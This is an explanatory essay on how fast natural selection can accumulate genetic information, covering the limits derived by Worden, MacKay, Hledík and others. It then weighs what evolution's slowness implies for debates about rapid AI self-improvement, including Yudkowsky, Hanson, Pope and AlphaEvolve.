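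Worden's limit holds for a single generation but not for a long series of them, because information grows with the square of the shift away from 50% good bits. One example is MacKay's model with a genome of 10,000 bits, free recombination and a very large population that starts out random. After one generation of removing the worse half, about 50.4% of the bits are good, a gain of 0.46 bits of information. After ten generations about 53% are good, a total gain of about 30 bits. With four offspring per pair, Worden's limit would have allowed 10 bits over those ten generations.

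MacKay calculated that a population can gain on the order of √G bits per generation with recombination, where G is the size of the genome in bits, compared with about one bit if variation comes from mutation alone. For a genome with 10⁸ bits of information, recombination could allow a gain of as many as 10,000 bits per generation. Worden replied that the model is irrelevant to real organisms, objecting in part that MacKay never properly defines information. MacKay's method does amount to counting good bits, but the 30 bits above come from the standard definition and still exceed Worden's limit.

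Worden mainly objects that fitness is not a sum of small independent contributions. A protein folds correctly only if many of its parts fit together, and a chain of chemical reactions in a cell stops if one enzyme fails. He argues that fitness is more like a product, which is zero if any factor is zero. But this alone does not defend his limit against MacKay's result, which still holds for products provided that no single fault is fatal. Taking logarithms turns a product into a sum without changing how individuals rank, and truncation selection depends only on rank.

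Counting protected bases can fail as a measure of genetic information when the same change is useful in one genome and harmful in another. Peck and Waxman describe an extreme model in which the effect of every base depends on all the others. A random genome of 5 million bases gets stuck after about 17 beneficial substitutions, because any further single change would be harmful. Selection then protects every base, so the count gives 10 million bits, although almost all of the sequence is still random. This is also a reason to distrust the 49-megabyte figure for humans. Real genomes lie somewhere between the two models, and nobody has shown exactly where.

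### Limits for a whole population

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a more general limit on how fast selection can add information. They define information by comparing which outcomes are likely with selection and without it. If selection fixes n bases and leaves the rest to chance, the genome contains 2n bits. If selection only makes some bases slightly more likely than others at a site, that site contributes a small fraction of a bit. *Quasilocalization under coupled mutation-selection dynamics* (2026) also uses a population without fitness differences as its baseline, because mutation alone can make some genotypes more common than others.

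The limit depends on how much fitness varies within the population. If genotype g makes up a share x of the population and has fitness w relative to the average, Hledík and colleagues define the cost of selection in one generation as

C = Σ x·w·log₂(w)

where the sum runs over all genotypes. If half the population dies and the survivors reproduce equally, C is exactly 1 bit, the amount Yudkowsky had assumed. But a population of N individuals can gain up to N × C bits per generation, or 2N × C in a sexual species where selection acts on both parents. The factor of N arises because selection influences the choice of every parent of every individual in the next generation.

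Populations approach this maximum only when selection on each locus is very weak, with s well below 1/N. When selection is strong, the yield can fall to one bit per unit of C. Hledík and colleagues say this is why Kimura and Worden, who left chance out of their calculations, arrived at much stricter limits.

With an effective population of 10,000 and a C of only 0.03, the formula allows up to 600 bits per generation. At that rate, selection could specify a tenth of the human genome in a million generations. Hledík and colleagues doubt that this happened, because some selection was probably strong and therefore inefficient, and environmental changes could have reversed earlier gains.

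They did not find a general limit on how much information selection can preserve. For unlinked loci under weak selection, they calculated that a population can maintain about N/[m(1 + 4Nm)] bits per unit of C. In very large populations this becomes 1/(4m²), which has the same form as the simulation result. For a population of 10,000 and an error rate of 10⁻⁸, it is about 10¹² bits, far more than the human genome can hold, so the limit must come from something else, such as genome size or interactions between genes. Under strong selection, the amount maintained per unit of C drops to about 0.7/m bits, close to the old bound. Species without recombination cannot maintain more than roughly ln(N)/m bits, whatever the value of C.

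In one simulation, a population of 40 individuals with 1,000 loci maintained 88 bits of information at a C of just 0.0012. Each locus held less than a tenth of a bit, but together the loci shifted the trait under selection far from its random value. A genome could store a lot of information this way even if selection on any single base were too weak to detect.

Galeota-Sprung, Sniegowski and Ewens (2020), in *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome*, applied Ewens's earlier argument about the fittest living individual to harmful mutations. If all 6 billion bases in a person's two genome copies were functional, each person would acquire about 60 harmful mutations. If these acted independently, a person with no harmful mutations would be about 10²⁶ times as fit as the average but, like Haldane's best genotype, would never exist. Galeota-Sprung and colleagues instead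 calculate the variance in the logarithm of fitness, which is *nus*, where *n* is the number of functional bases, *u* is the rate of harmful mutations per base and *s* is the harm each mutation does.

In this example nu is 60. With s = 0.001 the variance is 0.06, and if people averaged two children, the fittest person in a million would have about six, which is plausible. With s = 0.01 the fittest person would have more than 60 children. Whether harmful mutations limit the functional share of the genome therefore depends on how harmful they typically are.

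Comparisons of DNA between species suggest that at most about 15% of the human genome is functional, and they are better evidence for junk DNA than any of these limits. The ENCODE project, which mapped biochemical activity across the genome, assigned a function to 80%, but DNA can be biochemically active without selection preserving its sequence.

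## What does the slowness of evolution show about intelligence?

Yudkowsky published the 25-megabyte bound, which he later withdrew, one day after a related essay, *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* (2007), to which it was a sequel. In that essay, he used two standard formulas from population genetics to argue that natural selection is a slow and limited designer compared with a human. The next year he extended the comparison to AI. He reasoned that if brains design things so much faster than the process that produced them, a machine that could redesign itself might be faster still. The formulas are sound, but extending the argument to AI requires assumptions that cannot come from biology.

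### The arithmetic of a slow designer

For the duration of a sweep in a population of N individuals, Yudkowsky used the same formula as Stephan:

2 ln(N) / s generations

The formula follows from the odds of carrying the variant, which are the number of carriers divided by the number of non-carriers. The odds start near 1/N, when one individual has the variant, and end near N, when one individual lacks it. They grow by a factor of 1 + s per generation, so growing by a factor of N² takes about ln(N²)/s generations.

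A mutation with a 3% advantage would take 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000, and only 875 to spread through one five times as large. The strength of selection matters far more than population size. At the 50% advantage that Haldane estimated for the dark peppered moth, the spread would take roughly 50 generations.

The 768 generations are the duration of one sweep, not the spacing between sweeps, and Haldane's 1957 cost of selection plays no part in the calculation. Yudkowsky cites Haldane only for a 1927 article on the chance that a new mutation spreads at all, which is about 2s. Most new mutations, even useful ones, die out by chance while still rare. Let P be the chance that a mutation's line of descent survives. If each carrier has 1 + s offspring on average, and the number varies at random (a Poisson distribution), then

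1 − P = e^(−(1 + s)P)

For small s, the solution is P ≈ 2s. A mutation with a 3% advantage therefore has a 6% chance.

In a population of a million with 10⁻⁸ copying errors per base, a particular mutation arises about once every 100 generations. Each time, it has a 6% chance of succeeding, so the average wait for one that succeeds is about 1,700 generations, longer than the roughly 920 it then takes to spread. The wait is shorter if several different mutations would have the same effect.

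Selection is slowest at building things whose parts depend on each other. In Yudkowsky's example, variant A is useful by itself, while variant B gives a 5% advantage only to individuals who also have A. When only 1% of the population carries A, B's average advantage is 0.05% and its chance of spreading is 0.1%. Once everyone carries A, that chance is 10%. A third variant may then depend on B, and so on. At 1,000 generations per step and 25 years per generation, a hundred steps take 2.5 million years.

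This somewhat overstates the delay, because B already has half of its full advantage when half the population carries A. Independent sweeps can also run in parallel. At Weissman and Barton's limit of five sweeps per generation, 3,840 could finish in the 768 generations that one takes. So the formulas show that selection needs a very long time to produce a long chain of parts in which each is useful only after the one before it, but they don't show that a species changes slowly overall.

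### A programmer's afternoon

Yudkowsky contrasted evolution with a programmer who designs a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in one afternoon. The programmer can add a part because a later part will need it, and can change several parts at once. A single failed test may be enough to find the fault, and the programmer can judge which changes are worth trying before making them. The programmer can also post the code online for other people to copy, whereas a better venom that evolves in snakes does not spread to foxes.

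The comparison favours the programmer, who starts with languages, tools and training that other people took decades to develop. Yudkowsky also acknowledged that nobody could build a self-replicating system the size of a butterfly, and that he could not explain how human brains design so quickly.

Readers raised another difficulty in the comments on *Evolutions Are Stupid*. A 3% improvement may be worth 768 rounds of testing if each round takes little time and effort, even though the wait sounds absurd for a human planner. A computer that runs one round per second finishes in about 13 minutes. Blind search may also do better than reasoning when people know little about the problem.

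Yudkowsky replied that genetic algorithms, which mutate and select candidate solutions, could match people at adjusting a single shape to meet many criteria or at writing very short programs. He said they failed on anything larger because the number of possibilities grows exponentially. If there are 1,000 possible changes and one particular change helps, blind search needs about 1,000 trials. If five particular changes help only in combination, there are about 8 trillion combinations to try, which would take about three months at a million trials per second. Running trials quickly can therefore make up for searching blindly when improvements come one at a time, but much less when they depend on each other.

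### From brains to self-improving machines

In June 2008, Yudkowsky described both evolution and intelligence as optimization processes, his term for anything that steers outcomes into a small, preferred set of possibilities. Shuffling the parts of a car at random, for example, would almost never produce a vehicle. He put both processes on a single scale, where a process is more powerful if the results it reliably produces are less likely to occur by chance. Kimura had similarly measured the output of selection by how improbable a variant's takeover would be without it.

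The essay, *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, first appeared as *Optimization and the Singularity*. In it, Yudkowsky distinguishes an optimizer from what it produces. Natural selection produced cats and butterflies, which did not change how selection works. He counts cells, DNA and sexual recombination as rare exceptions that each began a new epoch. Human brains produce tools and sciences, some of which improve thinking, but people still have the same kind of brain as the first farmers. An AI that could rewrite its entire design would have no such fixed part, and each improvement could make it better at finding the next.

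The biological part of this argument is well supported. Natural selection is slow at building things with many dependent parts, yet it produced brains that build them quickly. So one optimizer can be vastly faster than another, and a poor designer can produce a better one. But evolution's slowness doesn't determine how fast a different designer can be, so none of this shows how much faster a machine could be than a human brain.

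For AI, the crux is how much each improvement helps with the next. Suppose that an AI's research ability, R, grows at the rate

dR/dt = c·Rᵏ

where c and k are constants. If k is 1, ability grows exponentially. If k is above 1, the percentage growth rate keeps rising, and on paper R becomes infinite in a finite time. If k is below 1, because new ideas get harder to find faster than the AI gets better at finding them, the percentage growth rate keeps falling. The formulas for sweeps contain nothing that corresponds to k.

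Yudkowsky drew his evidence from human ancestry. He argued that selection had acted on hominids with roughly constant power, and that each further step towards human intelligence had not taken exponentially longer. This is relevant, but intelligence has no agreed unit for counting the steps. He returned to the problem in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), where he also discussed a possible bias in the hominid evidence, which arises because anyone who can ask the question belongs to a lineage in which intelligence evolved, however unlikely that was. In 2008 he had called his argument "mere analogic reasoning", suitable at best for qualitative predictions.

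### Hanson's objections

The economist Robin Hanson replied to the essay on the day it is dated. He and Yudkowsky resumed the argument that November, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the exchange. ("Foom" is slang for very rapid self-improvement.) Like Yudkowsky, Hanson expected growth to accelerate. He extrapolated from earlier jumps in economic growth and thought the next major innovation could make the economy double about every month, but he disagreed with Yudkowsky about what causes such jumps.

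Hanson argued that if changes to the optimizer matter most, they should coincide with the biggest jumps in history. He listed five major events in the fossil record, from the first cells 3.8 billion years ago to the first multicellular animals 0.6 billion years ago, and found that perhaps two coincided with such changes. The arrivals of humans, farming and industry seemed to have raised growth rates by similar amounts. Hanson attributed farming to accumulated knowledge of plants and animals and thought it implausible that writing had caused it. He guessed that industry came from networks of specialists rather than from scientific thinking, which had appeared in many earlier times and places without much effect.

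Yudkowsky replied that he had not meant to make such a prediction. He considered farming important because it supported about a hundred times as many people, and therefore brains. He also objected to measuring progress by population or output, since wolves that hunt better but need more food may end up with a smaller population. For natural selection, he would rather measure how long a new adaptation takes to replace an old one.

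That measure would miss much of the benefit of sex, one of his main examples of a change to the optimizer. Recombination does not appear in the formula 2 ln(N)/s, so it does not shorten the sweep of a single variant. It helps by letting many sweeps succeed together, and this benefit would show up only in adaptations that need several variants. Without an agreed measure, the historical record can't settle the disagreement.

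Hanson's other objection was that an AI that can change its own code may not know which changes would be improvements. His example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart planned to use computer tools to build better tools, and use those to build still better ones. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team never became radically more productive. Hanson concluded that good tools require thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

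Yudkowsky thought the difference lay in how directly an optimizer's output feeds back into the optimizer. Engelbart's tools helped his engineers but didn't change their brains, so his case is weak evidence about a system that improves the researcher. Such a system would still need thousands of small insights, although many copies of an AI might form their own community.

### Did culture cause the human leap?

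Even if human history is a good guide to AI, the lesson depends on why humans pulled ahead. People who expect a "sharp left turn", a hypothetical sudden jump in AI capabilities that leaves methods for keeping AI safe behind, often point out that human abilities grew very rapidly after millions of years of slow genetic change. Quintin Pope (2023) argued in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that the cause of this rapid growth was peculiar to evolution.

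In Pope's explanation, most of what an animal learns disappears when it dies, and only its genes carry over. Humans, however, pass on part of their learning through culture. If a brain makes two updates per second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while selection updates the genes once. Even if only one ten-thousandth of that learning survives, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution. This is a rough illustration, since nobody knows how to compare a brain update with a genetic one.

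Pope argued that AI developers do not waste learning on this scale. They put most of their computing power into one large model instead of splitting it among millions of small ones, and they usually give its successor much more. So an AI has no comparable store of discarded learning to suddenly start using. Pope still thought AI could advance very quickly if it contributed to AI research or gathered its own training data, but he expected a less abrupt change than the one culture brought.

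Yudkowsky had made the same observation about animals in 2008, when he wrote that a cat's learning does not accumulate because it is lost when the cat dies. He and Pope agree on much of the biology, but Yudkowsky saw the rise of brains as one in a series of improvements in optimizers, while Pope saw the removal of a bottleneck that AI training does not have.

In *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* (2023), AI researcher Jan Kulveit disputed the biology. Many animals pass on more than genes. Their young imitate them, inherit useful microbes or take over structures such as beaver dams. In monkeys, about 10% of the neurons in two brain regions respond both when the animal makes a hand movement and when it sees another make it. Kulveit took this as a sign that animals had plenty of capacity to learn from their parents, and asked why such a large advantage would have gone unused.

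He suggested that culture may be a second evolutionary process, in which ideas replicate from brain to brain and compete. It could have begun once each person who had an idea passed it to more than one new person on average. In that case a small innovation might have set off a large change, and something similar could happen with AI. Pope could answer that beavers inherit dams without building better ones each generation, so the amount passed on matters less than whether it keeps growing. Neither account has been established, and Kulveit was sceptical of drawing strong conclusions from human evolution in either direction.

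Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, objected to the inference instead, in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023). He argued that if civilization had developed gradually over millions of years, people would have taken that as a reason to expect gradual progress in AI, so the opposite history must be some evidence for rapid progress. He also thought that AI systems doing AI research would closely resemble humans teaching other humans, the mechanism Pope had credited with the human leap. Mowshowitz is right that the history is evidence, but it is weak evidence because it is a single case with a disputed cause.

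Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a more cautious version of the argument in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their answer is "Probably". Their evidence is the difference between humans and chimpanzees, whose brains have much the same parts, although human brains are three or four times larger. They compare such a threshold to the point at which a nuclear reaction runs away, when each neutron produces more than one new neutron. They do not know what threshold human ancestors crossed or how close AI is to one. They also say that their case for danger requires only that AI keep improving until it surpasses people, not that it take off quickly.

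The book itself uses evolution for a different purpose. According to *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent*, the book's fourth chapter compares natural selection with gradient descent, the method that trains AI models by repeated small adjustments. Selection favoured reproduction, yet humans use contraception, so training an AI towards a goal may not produce an AI that wants that goal. This argument concerns what selection produces, so its strength does not depend on how fast selection works.

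### AI in AI research

Some recent AI systems combine selection with intelligence. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025), a language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores the results, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the previous method, based on Volker Strassen's work of 1969, needed 49. ShinkaEvolve, a similar system that Sakana AI released the same year, set a record for packing circles into a square after testing only about 150 programs. These results support Yudkowsky's view that blind variation makes selection so inefficient, because the systems keep selection but replace blind mutations with informed guesses. These systems work best where a computer can score the answer. AlphaEvolve also cut the training time of the models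 it runs on, but only by about 1%.

Even if AI took over a large share of AI research, the pace might not change much. If AI did a quarter of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only about 1.33 times as fast. The share AI can do may rise quickly. As Yudkowsky and Soares point out, the length of the tasks AI can complete, which the evaluation group METR tracks, has grown roughly exponentially over the last few years. But METR measures what AI can do, and progress also depends on computing power and on experiments that take time to run.
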